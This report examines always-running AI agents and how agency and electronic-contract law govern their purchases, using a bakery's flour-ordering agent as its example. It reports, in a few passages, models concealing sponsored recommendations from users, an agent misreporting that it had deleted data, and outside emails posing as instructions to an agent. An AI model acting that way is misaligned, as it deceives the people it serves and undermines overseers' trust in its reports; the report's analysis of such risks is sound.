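# When an always-running AI agent exceeds its authority, and how that authority is withdrawn

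## Agents that run without being asked, and the law of acting for others

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, such as sending an email, editing a file, filling in a web form or placing an order. Early agents mostly waited for a request, did the job and stopped. An always-running agent goes idle until a clock or an outside event starts it again, and then acts on instructions that its deployer may have written weeks before. The deployer is the person or firm that sets an agent to work on the deployer's own affairs. The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent product.

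Courts have long dealt with people who act for others over months or years, mostly out of sight, such as a shop's buyer, a rent collector, or a ship's captain in a foreign port. The rules they developed, known as the law of agency, determine what such a person may do, when the permission ends, and who must honour a deal that went beyond it. An always-running AI agent raises the same problems, so the law of agency is the obvious place to look for answers, although calling the software an "agent" does not settle its legal status.

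### What starts a run

An AI model computes only when some program sends it input. When an agent seems to act on its own, ordinary software has sent the model a message in place of a person. A run is one cycle of activity, from the trigger until the agent goes idle again.

The simplest trigger is a timer. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that users typically instruct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram, made this design famous in early 2026 under the name "heartbeat". OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes how it worked in mid-2026. Every 30 minutes by default (every hour with some kinds of login), the program sent the model a fixed message with instructions to read a checklist file, follow it strictly, ignore tasks from earlier chats, and reply with a set code if nothing needed attention. The program discarded that reply, so the owner saw nothing. If the checklist was empty,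 the program skipped the run to save money, but if the file was missing, the run went ahead and the model decided what to do.

OpenClaw has since dropped the name "heartbeat", but its agents still run without being asked. OpenClaw 2.0 came out in September 2026 with changes to scheduled work, among many others, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026). By late November, OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explained how to convert old heartbeats into ordinary scheduled jobs. A new installation now comes with one such job, the "Proactive check", already switched on, and it normally runs every 30 minutes.

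A scheduled job is narrower than a general check of this kind because it ties one task to a set time. OpenClaw's *Automation* gives the examples of a report at nine each morning, a weekly analysis and a single reminder in 20 minutes.

The remaining kind of trigger is an event, such as a new email or a signal from another company's computer. The deployer does not set the time of these runs. With an email trigger, the sender determines when the agent runs and may be a stranger, which is presumably why OpenClaw's email trigger screens senders before it starts anything.

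### The products in late 2026

Large companies now sell the same thing to ordinary customers. OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, the launch announcement of September 29, 2026, calls dots "always-on agents". Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026) reports that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. At first only the more expensive plans included dots, but on December 2 OpenAI extended access to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes dots as assistants that take on "ongoing responsibilities" and find ways to help before the user asks.

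ChatGPT also has a simpler feature, scheduled tasks. Users can set a task to run at a set time or in response to an event in a connected app, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. Anthropic's equivalent for workplaces is the routine, a standing job that a user sets up by writing to Claude in a team's chat channel. Routines were still in public beta in July 2026. Anthropic's *Set up routines* describes jobs that run every weekday at nine, watch other channels for a topic, or respond when a proposed code change moves forward.

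An agent can start work without being asked and still need a person's approval to act. Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions. Their purchase feature, which *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) described as newly open to Plus users in the United States, completes a purchase only with the user's approval. In one of OpenAI's own examples, a dot notices that a television has dropped in price since the user bought it, checks the shop's price-match policy, and waits for the user's approval before requesting the refund. Such approval restores a human decision just before the act, which removes most of the legal difficulty.

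The deployer can usually change which acts an agent may take without approval. Users of dots "define what they can do on their own", according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), and OpenClaw's owners can write standing orders that let it do whole classes of work without approval. The hard cases are those where the agent spends money or sends a message without needing approval, and nobody checks until afterwards.

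### How standing authority differs from a single instruction

When a person types a request and waits, the agent acts within minutes, and the person knows roughly how things stand, sees the result and can stop the agent. Nobody is in that position when an agent runs at three in the morning. That run relies on standing authority, which is permission to act repeatedly over time without a new instruction for each act. The words and settings by which the deployer gives that permission are the grant, and they stay the same while prices, stock and staff change. For example, an Anthropic routine keeps running after the employee who created it has left the organisation, until somebody in the channel disables it or the employee is also removed from the channel.

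An employee remembers last week's conversation, whereas a model works from the text that the program supplies for each run. OpenClaw lets an owner start each check without any conversation history, which costs less and keeps the agent from resuming tasks that are over. But if the owner mentions in a chat on Monday that a project is off, the agent may still be working from the old checklist on Tuesday. The standard half-hourly check does share the agent's main conversation, so whether the agent sees the cancellation can depend on a setting that many owners have probably never looked at.

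Repetition is another problem. A timer that fires every 30 minutes produces 48 runs a day, or about 17,500 a year. A misreading that would lead a person to place one embarrassing order can recur every half hour.

In the commentary *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Winston Ma of NYU School of Law observes that OpenClaw agents start on a timer, often while the user sleeps, and send emails and execute transactions in the user's name. Ma finds that this arrangement fits agency well but fits trusteeship even better, partly because a trustee has standing authority and does not wait for instructions.

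That last step is doubtful, because many ordinary legal agents also hold standing authority. A purchasing manager, for example, does not need new orders each day. A trustee differs in holding title to property for someone else's benefit, generally without having to take that person's instructions, and Ma concedes that an AI agent holds title to nothing. A deployer who keeps the money and can change the instructions at any time looks much more like an agent's principal.

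### Principal, agent and third party

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) is the main statement of the American rules on acting for others. The Institute is a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, and its Restatements summarise the decisions of American courts as numbered rules. A Restatement does not bind any court by itself, but judges often cite it and adopt its wording.

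Agency arises when one person, the principal, shows assent to another person acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the other person consents. This report calls that other person the legal agent, to distinguish them from the software. A third party is an outsider who deals with the legal agent, such as a seller or a bank. The relationship between principal and legal agent is fiduciary, which means that the legal agent owes the principal loyalty and may not use the position for private gain. The legal agent must also stay within the authority given and obey lawful instructions. Agency is powerful because the legal agent can negotiate a contract that binds the principal.

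Whether that happens depends on authority, which comes in two main forms. Suppose a restaurant owner tells the manager to buy fish at the market each morning and spend no more than $500 a day.

The manager who buys $400 of cod has actual authority. A legal agent has such authority when, "at the time of taking action", the agent reasonably believes that the principal wishes the act, and that belief fits what the principal has conveyed to the agent. The American Law Institute calls this conveying "manifestation", which includes conduct as well as speech. Because the test applies at the time of action, a court can assess every purchase made under standing authority on the facts as they looked that morning, not just on the day the authority was granted.

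Actual authority has an express part and an implied part. The express part is what the principal stated. Here the owner stated the goods (fish), the time (each morning) and the amount ($500). Implied authority covers unstated acts that are necessary or incidental to the principal's aims, as a reasonable agent would understand those aims. The owner never mentioned ice, but the manager may buy some because fish spoils on the way home.

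Apparent authority rests on what the outsider believes. Suppose the owner once introduced the manager to a stallholder as the person who buys for the restaurant, and never mentioned the $500 limit. The manager later buys $700 of lobster from the stallholder on the restaurant's account. The manager had no actual authority to do this and has broken a duty to the owner. The owner must still pay, because the stallholder reasonably believed that the manager had authority, and believed it because of something the owner did. If the stallholder had only the manager's word, there would be no apparent authority. The rule also covers "an agent or other actor", so a person can have this power over someone else's affairs without being that person's legal agent.

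English law uses nearly the same terms. Actual authority can be express or implied. English judges also call apparent authority "ostensible authority", and they trace it to a "representation" by the principal.

### A bakery that buys its flour through an AI agent

The example from here on is a bakery owner who sets an AI agent to keep flour in stock. The agent runs on every hour and half hour, day and night. The only other terms are that it may order from three named suppliers, up to $2,000 an order and $6,000 a calendar month, without asking the owner first.

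The owner is the deployer and, if agency law fits, is in the principal's position. The suppliers are third parties. The agent runs 1,440 times in a 30-day month, but three orders at the maximum size use up the month's budget, so nearly every run should end without an order. Without the monthly limit, an agent that misread the stock level and ordered at every run could spend $96,000 in a day, even with each order limited to $2,000.

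Suppose an order arrives that the owner did not want and refuses to pay for. The owner, or a court, has to work through these questions in sequence, because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary. For instance, if the agent had actual authority for the purchase, the owner owes the price whatever the supplier believed.

1. Does agency law apply? Its definition requires two persons who consent, and it is doubtful that software can be one of them.
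2. What did the owner grant? The answer lies in the owner's instructions and in the settings of the product, which may not agree.
3. What did the grant imply? Any purchase involves choices that the owner never spelled out.
4. Has the authority lapsed? Circumstances can change so far that a sensible agent would see that the principal no longer wants the act, even though nobody has cancelled anything.
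5. Did someone revoke it? Revocation is the principal's own withdrawal of actual authority. It raises the questions of who may do this and when it takes effect.
6. Did the system stop? An owner can withdraw permission at noon and the timer can still fire at half past twelve, with a password that the supplier's website still accepts.
7. Who relied on the agent? A supplier that had good reason to think the agent still bought for the bakery may be able to hold the owner to the order.
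8. Who pays? The candidates are the owner, the supplier and the developer. A human buyer who overspent would be on the list too, but the AI agent has no money and nobody can sue it.

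## Deciding whether agency law applies to software

The prevailing American view treats the software that orders the bakery's flour as a tool, like a telephone, rather than as the owner's legal agent. The owner may well have to pay for the flour anyway, but under contract law. Agency law serves as an analogy, and scholars disagree about how far to rely on it.

### Why a program is not a legal agent

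In 2006, the American Law Institute treated computer programs as tools, describing them in a comment in its Restatement as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that the Institute qualified this with "at present", which suggests that better technology could lead to a different rule.

Deborah DeMott, who drafted that Restatement as its sole Reporter, applies the tool view to today's AI agents in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). According to Mik's review of the article, *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), DeMott argues that software falls outside the definition of agency because it is not a person and cannot consent. A legal agent must also answer for losses it causes to the principal or to outsiders, which requires assets, and software owns nothing. The argument applies no matter how independently the software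 operates.

The law recognises many nonhuman persons, chiefly companies, but lawmakers create them. Mik stresses that legal capacity comes from a legislator's decision and that no amount of computing power produces it. If that is right, a bakery owner who upgrades to a more capable model is no closer to having a legal agent. Even a statute granting personhood might not achieve much. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) carries the abstract of a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Rajagopalan observes that for two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have acted through human officeholders, whom a court can find, question and replace. Software granted personhood would still need someone to respond to a court summons on its behalf.

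It is less obvious that software can consent. A program told to keep flour in stock may well reply that it will, and courts generally judge assent by outward conduct, but the reply commits nobody. A human buyer who says yes could have refused, and takes on duties that the owner can enforce. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) makes the related point that people build software and set it running without mutual assent.

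Some scholars reject the tool view, and Kolt collects arguments from both sides. John Fischer wrote in 1997 that when a business uses a computer as it would use a human agent, the law should treat the two alike. Matthew Scherer argued in 2018 that agency law already accounts for legal agents who exercise discretion and sometimes defy their instructions. That description fits an AI agent better than it fits a telephone.

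A principal is not liable for acts beyond a legal agent's actual or apparent authority. Simon Chesterman objected in 2021 that calling software a legal agent could therefore release the deployer in the very cases where the software goes furthest beyond its authority. The supplier could not sue the software instead, as it could a human buyer. Another suggestion in the literature is to treat agency as a spectrum, with a stronger case for applying the doctrine as software becomes more autonomous. This does not answer Chesterman's objection, which also gets stronger as autonomy increases.

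### Apparent authority without a legal agent

DeMott would keep one part of agency law for AI agents, the doctrine of apparent authority. If a business presents a tool as able to deal on its behalf, the doctrine could give people who relied on the tool what DeMott calls "anchor points for liability". This fits a flour supplier's position well, because the supplier cannot read the owner's instructions or tell whether the software is following them.

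Mik doubts that the doctrine of apparent authority is needed. If the AI agent is a tool, its user is liable for what it does, regardless of what anyone believed about its authority. Mik also doubts that the doctrine would often apply, because it requires an outsider who perceives two parties, one acting for the other. A customer who deals with a shopping bot on Amazon's website probably sees only Amazon, and the tribunal in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) treated an airline's chatbot as part of its website. When two AI agents deal with each other, it is even harder to find anyone who believes that one party is acting for another.

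What the outsider perceives depends on how the agent communicates. A supplier that receives the bakery's orders through its web form, under the owner's account, sees only one customer. If the orders come in emails signed by a "purchasing assistant", the supplier may well think an assistant sent them, perhaps a human one.

The claim that the doctrine is redundant holds for an ordinary order, but apparent authority and the rule that users answer for their tools have different limits. Suppose the owner has told a supplier that no order will exceed $2,000, and the agent then orders $5,000 of flour. The supplier cannot reasonably believe that the owner authorised this, so apparent authority does not bind the owner. A flat tool rule would still make the owner pay the $5,000. If used alone, the tool rule therefore needs another limit, and recent work on electronic contracts offers one.

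### Agency law as an analogy

Agency law may help explain AI agents even if it does not govern them. Kolt uses it as an "analytic lens" and leaves aside whether courts should apply it. Legal agents tend to know more than their principals, and their instructions never fully define their authority. They can also be disloyal and may delegate work to others. Kolt finds a version of each problem in AI agents. In one of Kolt's examples, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction does not specify which platform the agent may use, which customers it may target or how it may market the goods.

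Kolt is less hopeful about the traditional ways employers control human agents, which are pay, supervision and the threat of a lawsuit. Financial rewards may not change how a program pursues its goal, people may be unable to supervise it at the speed and scale at which it works, and it is unclear how anyone would penalise it.

Desai, a lawyer, and Riedl, a computer scientist, think engineers can do much of this work. They treat agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid", which software can often meet by means that would not work on people. For example, a human buyer can ignore a spending limit, but the bakery's agent cannot place an order above $2,000 if the payment system rejects it. The seller's system is a further check, since an AI agent can buy online only through an interface that the seller provides. Desai and Riedl also fault Kolt for concentrating on harm to principals and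 neglecting third parties, whom much of agency law exists to protect. They concede that computer science has nothing like the duty of loyalty, and they want developers to include that duty when they train models to act on human values.

Specifications are difficult because somebody has to write them beforehand. A limit of $2,000 is easy to enforce in code, but it is harder to enforce an instruction to stop buying flour when a sensible buyer would see that the owner no longer wants it. Cheong, Hua and colleagues describe this as a general problem in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*. A duty is a standard by which a court judges a human agent's conduct, but for software it becomes a design requirement that the user or provider must foresee and build in.

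Cheong and colleagues also believe that the analogy misleads people who use AI agents. They test the agents against the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience, and find that they fall short on all four. On loyalty, they cite a study of 23 language models in commercial settings. When the operator gave them hidden instructions to promote sponsored products, most of the models recommended those products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. A human buyer who took secret commissions from a flour supplier would have to hand them over to the bakery. If the agent's developer had a similar arrangement with the supplier, the bakery's owner might never learn why the agent kept choosing that supplier.

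The underlying problem is that several companies steer the same software before its owner gives it any instructions. One trains the model, another may host it, and a third may build the product around it. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that the hidden influence of these "shadow principals" threatens the aims of agency law, but would rather rework the law than abandon it.

*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous conference submission that argues much the same as Cheong and colleagues, warns that the analogy "invites misplaced reliance" by consumers. It also describes a fictitious literary agency that uses AI agents to pitch manuscripts to publishers. The agency itself, which can consent and has assets, may be the writer's legal agent. A bakery owner could be in a similar position if the company behind the software agreed to act as the bakery's buyer. Most software companies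 are unlikely to agree to that, and their terms of service tend to limit what a disappointed customer can recover.

Cheong and colleagues want builders to tell users outright that the product is not a fiduciary. That is good advice, and much of agency law can still be used when builders follow it. We can ask whether an order fell within the owner's instructions without believing that the software is loyal. The rules on authority concern what one person conveyed and how another could reasonably understand it, so they are useful for interpreting a grant of authority even when a machine is reading it.

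### How electronic-contract law binds the user

Businesses were making contracts by computer long before language models, and lawmakers had to decide whether those contracts were valid. The main American text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model statute that nearly every state has adopted. Under section 14, the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract for them even if no individual knew of or reviewed what the programs did. A person can also form a contract by dealing with another party's program.

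The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without human review. The term is unfortunate because the official comment describes such a program as a tool of the person who uses it, so the supplier need not prove that anyone gave the program authority. The drafters did foresee programs that would learn from experience, and they left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

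Section 14 rules out the argument that there was no contract because no human approved the particular order. It leaves to ordinary law the terms of the contract and what happens when the program orders something its user never wanted.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, or UNCITRAL (2025), adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. This one covers AI agents because it applies to any computer system that can act without a person's review or intervention, including a "non-deterministic" system, which may produce different outputs from the same input. Article 5 protects the validity of contracts that such systems make. Under Article 7, a system's action is attributed by whatever procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system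 for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny this.

Suppose the bakery's agent misreads the stock record and orders $1,900 of flour when the storeroom is already full. The owner uses the agent to buy flour, so the order is the owner's. The only special exception is in Article 8, which prevents the supplier from relying on the order if the owner could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew or should have known that the owner did not expect it. A single order of the usual size would not make the supplier suspicious, so the owner would have to pay. If the agent sent the supplier the same order every half hour through the night, the supplier should suspect a fault well before morning.

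Article 8 supplies the limit that the tool rule lacked. In the earlier example, the supplier knew of the $2,000 ceiling and had every reason to think that the owner did not expect a $5,000 order. The owner would still have to show that the order was not reasonably foreseeable, which would be hard if the agent had already ignored the ceiling twice that month. On both conditions, a court would look only at the two businesses, not at what the software believed or knew.

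Outside contract law, too, lawmakers are stopping defendants from blaming the software. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) mentions a California statute that bars the argument that an AI caused the alleged harm autonomously.

### Whose knowledge counted in Quoine v B2C2

Some contract rules depend on what a party knew, and Singapore's Court of Appeal had to apply one to a program in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program designed largely by one of B2C2's directors. He had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case the program ran short of market data. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut the exchange off from outside prices. Quoine's system began automatically closing some customers' positions, and B2C2's program sold those customers ether at about the fallback price, roughly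 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine relied on the doctrine of mistake, under which a contract can fail if one party was mistaken about a term and the other party knew it. Since programs had made these contracts, the court had to decide whose knowledge to examine. The majority chose the programmer's, because B2C2's program was deterministic and its behaviour reflected what the programmer had put into it. The majority considered what the programmer knew from the time the program was written until the trades. It found that the programmer had not chosen the fallback price knowing that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it and intending to profit from the mistake. It also held that the buyers were mistaken about how the exchange worked rather than about a term of the contracts, and B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

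Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked how an honest and reasonable trader who knew of the trades at the time would have seen them, and he thought that trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's approach is hard to apply to the bakery. Language models in ordinary use are often not deterministic, and no line of code fixes the size of Tuesday's order. In *Quoine*, the programmer was also a director of the company that used the program. In the bakery, the developer built the software and the owner wrote the instructions, so "the programmer" could mean either. Mance's approach avoids both difficulties because it replaces the program with an imagined person who sees the facts as they stand.

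### Whose belief could stand in for the software's

Actual authority raises the same problem because it depends on the legal agent's reasonable belief that the principal wishes the act. Desai and Riedl quote the Restatement's comment that an agent lacks authority if it did not hold that belief or could not reasonably have held it. Because the test requires an actual belief, anyone who applies it to software has to find that belief somewhere other than in the software.

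Suppose flour arrives at the bakery on Monday and nobody enters it in the stock record. At 2:30 on Tuesday morning, the agent reads a record that shows almost no flour and orders $1,900 worth from a named supplier. The order is within every limit, but the owner knows the storeroom is full.

One option is to ask what a reasonable human buyer would have believed in the software's place. Working from the same record, that buyer would have believed the owner wanted flour, so the agent had actual authority and the owner owes the price. This seems fair, because the bakery could have kept its record up to date. If the agent had also received a note about Monday's delivery, a reasonable buyer would not have believed the owner wanted flour, and the agent would have lacked actual authority.

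It is hard to decide what the imagined buyer knows. The software cannot glance into the storeroom as a human buyer might, but it might have gone through 10,000 emails overnight, which no human could. The most workable version gives the imagined buyer ordinary judgement and the information that the software had in that run or could readily have looked up. Cheong and colleagues object, in discussing the duty of care, that no professional standard exists for AI agents. But people have long bought flour for bakeries, so a court could hear evidence of how a competent buyer behaves.

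The deployer's own belief is a worse substitute. The owner did not want more flour on Tuesday morning, so the order would be unauthorised. But the test would then be whether the owner wanted the order, and an owner with an unwelcome invoice will always say no. Unspoken wishes are not supposed to count, which is why actual authority depends on what the principal conveyed. A court could instead use the owner's belief on the day of the grant, when the owner expected the software to buy whenever the record showed low stock. That would authorise Tuesday's order, but also every later order that fitted the original words, however much had changed since.

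The remaining option is to use the beliefs of the designer, who knows nothing about the bakery. A designer can hold only general beliefs, such as that users want an order when recorded stock is low and the limits allow it. Tuesday's order would pass this test, as would nearly anything else the product did as designed, but an order caused by a software fault would fail even if it looked sensible from the bakery's records. What the owner had authorised would then depend on engineering details that neither the owner nor the supplier could check. If one company trained the model and another built the product, the court might also have to choose between designers.

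The reasonable buyer is the best of these stand-ins, but it tests only whether a belief would be reasonable, not whether the agent held it. A human buyer who privately realised that the storeroom was full would lack actual authority, even if most buyers would have been fooled. The nearest equivalent in software is an agent logging, just before it places the order, that the stock record may be out of date. Cheong and colleagues cite research showing that a model's written reasoning does not faithfully record how it reached its answer. Such a log entry would therefore be weak evidence of anything like a belief, though good evidence of the information available in that run.

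The choice can affect who pays. Suppose the supplier that received Tuesday's order had also made Monday's delivery, and so had reason to suspect a duplicate. Article 8 of the UNCITRAL text might then release the owner, although an owner who neglects the stock record would struggle to show that the order was unforeseeable. If the agent had actual authority, agency law would not release the owner on that ground, and the owner would have to rely on contract rules such as mistake.

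### What the owner would count as knowing

Treating the software as a legal agent would also expand what its owner is considered to know. Under the rule of imputed knowledge, a principal generally has notice of facts that its legal agent knows, if they are material to the agent's duties. This prevents a principal from using an agent to insulate itself from bad news. According to Mik, deployers and developers could therefore count as knowing all the material information that the AI agent had processed or inferred, and perhaps whatever it could reasonably have inferred. DeMott presents this as an awkward result of calling software an agent, but also suggests that it could simplify litigation over systems that outsiders cannot see into.

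Suppose a supplier emails the bakery at two in the morning to say that last week's flour may contain metal fragments. The agent opens the message while looking for prices, finds none and goes idle. At six the owner starts selling bread made with that flour. If information the software receives counts as the owner's knowledge, the owner legally knew of the danger when selling the bread.

That result is harsh, though not absurd. A human buyer who read the email would have had a duty to pass it on, and that duty is a large part of the case for imputing an agent's knowledge to the principal. Software passes on only what its design and instructions cause it to. But an owner who hands the inbox to a program has chosen to stop reading it. A court might reach the same result without agency law, by finding that the owner had reason to know what was in the bakery's own mail.

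Much depends on what counts as "processed". Anyone can later find an email in the log of a run, but information that a model absorbed in training is harder to find because it lies somewhere in the billions of numbers that make up the model. Mik warns that such "knowledge" is difficult to extract, and Kolt calls finding out what an AI agent knows an open scientific question. If the training data included a news story about a supplier's safety record, nobody could say with confidence whether the bakery's agent "knew" it.

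An AI agent also doesn't keep all its information in one place. The run at two o'clock may read the warning, while the run at half past two starts with no history and orders more of the same flour. Cheong and colleagues describe an AI agent that told a researcher it had deleted certain names. It had removed them from a memory file, but they were still in the text of the current session.

A defensible rule would treat the owner as knowing the contents of material messages that the system recorded in a form the owner could have read, but not anything that exists only inside the model. Even this rule would give owners a good reason to connect the agent to fewer mailboxes.

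## Writing the grant: express authority, limits and expiry

The bakery owner can prevent many later disputes by stating the agent's express authority in detail. The current terms set no end date and never require the agent to stop and ask. A fuller grant would state the agent's purpose, the acts it may perform, the parties it may deal with, what starts a run, how much it may spend, which acts need approval, when it must stop and ask, how long its authority lasts, and who may change any of these terms.

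### What OpenClaw's standing orders contain

OpenClaw's *Standing orders* gives owners a template for such a grant, with four headings for each program of work. "Scope" covers what the agent may do, and "triggers" covers when it acts. "Approval gates" are the steps that need a person's sign-off, and "escalation rules" cover when the agent should stop and ask for help. The owner writes the orders in ordinary English in a file that the software shows the model at the start of every session. A separate scheduled job starts the work and refers back to the orders.

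One sample order covers a weekly status report. Every Friday at four, the agent collects the figures, writes the report and delivers it. It needs no approval for a standard report, but it must ask for help if a data source is down or the figures are more than two standard deviations from normal. The order forbids the agent to send the report outside the organisation, alter the source data, or withhold the report because the numbers look bad.

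The template has no headings for counterparties, a spending ceiling, who may amend the orders or how long the authority lasts. OpenClaw describes the authority as "permanent". In one sample order, for processing financial records, any single item above $500 triggers an immediate alert, which informs the owner of the payment but does not stop it.

In another sample, the agent's authority grows over time when it should shrink. The owner reviews every social media post for the first 30 days, and after that the agent has standing approval, so it gains authority even if the owner has forgotten about the arrangement. The file is free text, so owners can add whatever terms they like, but most people probably won't add any beyond those already on the form.

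### Tight and loose terms

The safest grant combines a broad purpose with a narrow list of permitted acts. A narrow purpose, such as "keep between 10 and 20 sacks of white bread flour in the storeroom", is easy to check but becomes wrong as soon as the bakery switches to rye. "Keep flour in stock" would still be right, and the agent (and perhaps a judge) can use it to understand what the other limits are for. But people can understand broad words differently without noticing. The law firm FBT Gibbons gives the example of an instruction to reorder "the usual" printer toner, which could mean the last toner bought, the one bought most often, the preferred brand or the employer's approved one.

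That list could allow only placing orders. The owner would then know what to expect, but the agent could not return a split sack or move a delivery from a day when the shop is closed. "Manage the flour supply" would cover both, but might also cover a two-year supply contract. FBT Gibbons makes the same point with a permission to spend $500 on office supplies, which leaves open whether the agent may take out a bundled subscription or pay extra for fast delivery. Prohibitions help, and OpenClaw also advises using them. A ban on subscriptions and credit agreements would place almost no restriction on an agent that buys flour. No list covers everything, and the rules on implied authority deal with acts the grant did not mention.

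Naming the suppliers in the grant keeps the agent from buying from strangers, including a fraudster who emails it an unbeatable price. The grant should identify each supplier by its web address or account number, because anyone can copy a name. However, if all three suppliers run out, the agent can't buy from a fourth that still has plenty. It also won't find out if the fourth is cheaper.

Frequent runs catch a shortage early, but that matters much less for flour than for a web server. A bakery that checked its stock once a day, shortly before its suppliers' order deadline, would lose very little, and the agent would have one chance a day to make a mistake instead of 48. Event triggers make more sense for urgent news, such as a safety recall, although they let outsiders decide when the agent runs.

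A low limit per order caps the damage from any one mistake. But when the price of flour rises, the agent must split a normal purchase into two orders and pay for two deliveries. Once the agent is allowed to split purchases, the limit per order gives little protection, and the owner has to rely mainly on a monthly limit. The owner should state whether the limits include tax and delivery, and should tell suppliers what the limits are so that none can rely on apparent authority for a larger order.

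It makes sense to require the owner's approval only for acts that are rare or hard to undo, such as a first order from a new supplier. Requiring it for every order would be the tightest setting, but an owner who receives ten requests a day will soon approve them without reading, and a request sent at three in the morning waits until the owner wakes up. OpenClaw suggests starting with narrow authority and expanding it as trust builds. That is sensible if the owner makes each expansion deliberately, but less so if it happens automatically after 30 days.

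Rules on when to stop and ask can use numbers or judgement. One of OpenClaw's sample rules is to report a failure after two failed retries and not guess. Precise rules like this are easy to apply, but they miss problems their author did not foresee. An instruction to stop "if something looks wrong" covers everything, but it depends on the model's judgement, which may be what has failed. The bakery could use both, with numerical rules for the most likely faults, such as a stock record that nobody has updated for three days or a second order within 48 hours. The grant should also cover what the agent does if the owner does not reply. For purchases, the agent should treat no reply as a refusal.

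An expiry date forces the owner to review the grant. It protects against changes that nobody foresaw, including the owner forgetting that the agent exists. The authority may lapse when it is needed, such as on a busy Saturday when the storeroom is empty, but a reminder a week earlier would usually prevent that. An open-ended grant is more convenient, but every safeguard then depends on someone remembering to act.

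The last term sets who may change the grant. Any member of staff should be able to pause the agent, so that a baker who finds the oven broken can stop the flour orders without the owner. Only the owner should be able to widen what the agent does. If anyone could, a supplier's email asking it to "double the usual order from now on" might pass for an instruction. The agent should not be able to edit its own instructions either, which takes some care when they are in a file and the agent's work includes changing files.

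### Written limits and enforced limits

A standing order is text that a model reads. If the model misreads a $2,000 limit or loses track of it in a long session, nothing in the text stops a purchase above that amount. A limit in an outside system, such as a bank's card controls or the supplier's website, applies whatever the model does. OpenClaw's standing orders have no such limit unless the owner adds one.

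Outside systems can enforce only what they can measure. A bank can see a payment's amount and payee, but not that the storeroom is full. FBT Gibbons therefore warns against confusing permission with authority. A platform may be able to show that a purchase was below the threshold and followed its substitution rule, but the customer can still reply that nobody authorised it.

The owner's words and the settings can also conflict. Suppose the owner writes "$2,000 an order" and the bank's default limit on the card is $5,000. The express authority is still $2,000, because a reasonable buyer would not take a bank's default as the owner's wish to spend more, but the owner is exposed to charges of up to $5,000. If the owner personally lowered the card limit to $1,000 last week, a reasonable buyer would see that as a newer instruction and at least ask before trying to pay another way.

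Another weakness of a payment limit is that it doesn't cap debts. If a supplier takes orders by email and invoices at the end of the month, the agent can commit the bakery to $10,000 of flour without using the card. To cover such orders, a limit has to apply when the agent sends them.

### How much the bakery could lose

With enforced limits, the owner can calculate the worst case without knowing anything about the model. The figures below assume the agent places one maximum-size order on every run until something stops it.

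| Limits that an outside system enforces | Most the agent can spend |
|---|---|
| $2,000 an order | $96,000 a day |
| The same, plus $6,000 a calendar month | $6,000 in a month, or $12,000 in one night across a month's end |
| The same, plus expiry after 90 calendar days | $24,000 in total |
| $2,000 an order, $6,000 in any 30 days, expiry after 90 days | $18,000 in total |

The first row would have no maximum at all if the agent could place several orders in one run.

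The monthly limit greatly reduces the exposure, but it resets at midnight on the last day of the month. An agent that orders at 10:30, 11:00 and 11:30 that evening uses up that month's budget, and its next three runs use up the next month's. The owner owes $12,000 after two and a half hours. A limit on spending in any 30-day period prevents this, but the system then has to keep a running total instead of resetting a counter.

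Without an expiry date, the exposure is $72,000 a year for as long as the agent runs. If the software counts calendar days and includes the first, a 90-day grant can include parts of at most four calendar months, for example from January 31 to April 30 in a non-leap year. The maximum is then four budgets of $6,000, or $24,000. But if the software adds 90 periods of 24 hours to a grant made at noon on the same January 31, the grant ends at noon on May 1. The May budget is then available for half a day, which raises the maximum to $30,000. Writing the last date into the grant avoids this ambiguity.

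These figures are for spending, and the bakery's loss would be smaller because it would have some of the flour it paid for. They hold only if the limits are enforced. If the $6,000 limit exists only in the agent's instructions, the owner's worst case is still the one in the first row.

### A fresh permission for every run

A standing permission has to last for months, so it is dangerous to leave it with software that anyone might mislead. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes splitting the permission in two. In its system, AgentBound, a long-lived "standing delegation" cannot be used to buy anything, only to produce a short-lived "task delegation" for each run.

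The bakery's owner would sign a standing delegation that identifies the agent and sets its maximum scope, schedule and expiry date. When the timer fires at 2:30, the system checks that this delegation is still valid and fetches the owner's current rules, which Kaul and colleagues call a constitution. It then issues a task delegation for that run alone, with its own number, a narrower scope and an early expiry. The task delegation also contains a hash of the rules, a short code computed from their text that would no longer match if anyone changed a word.

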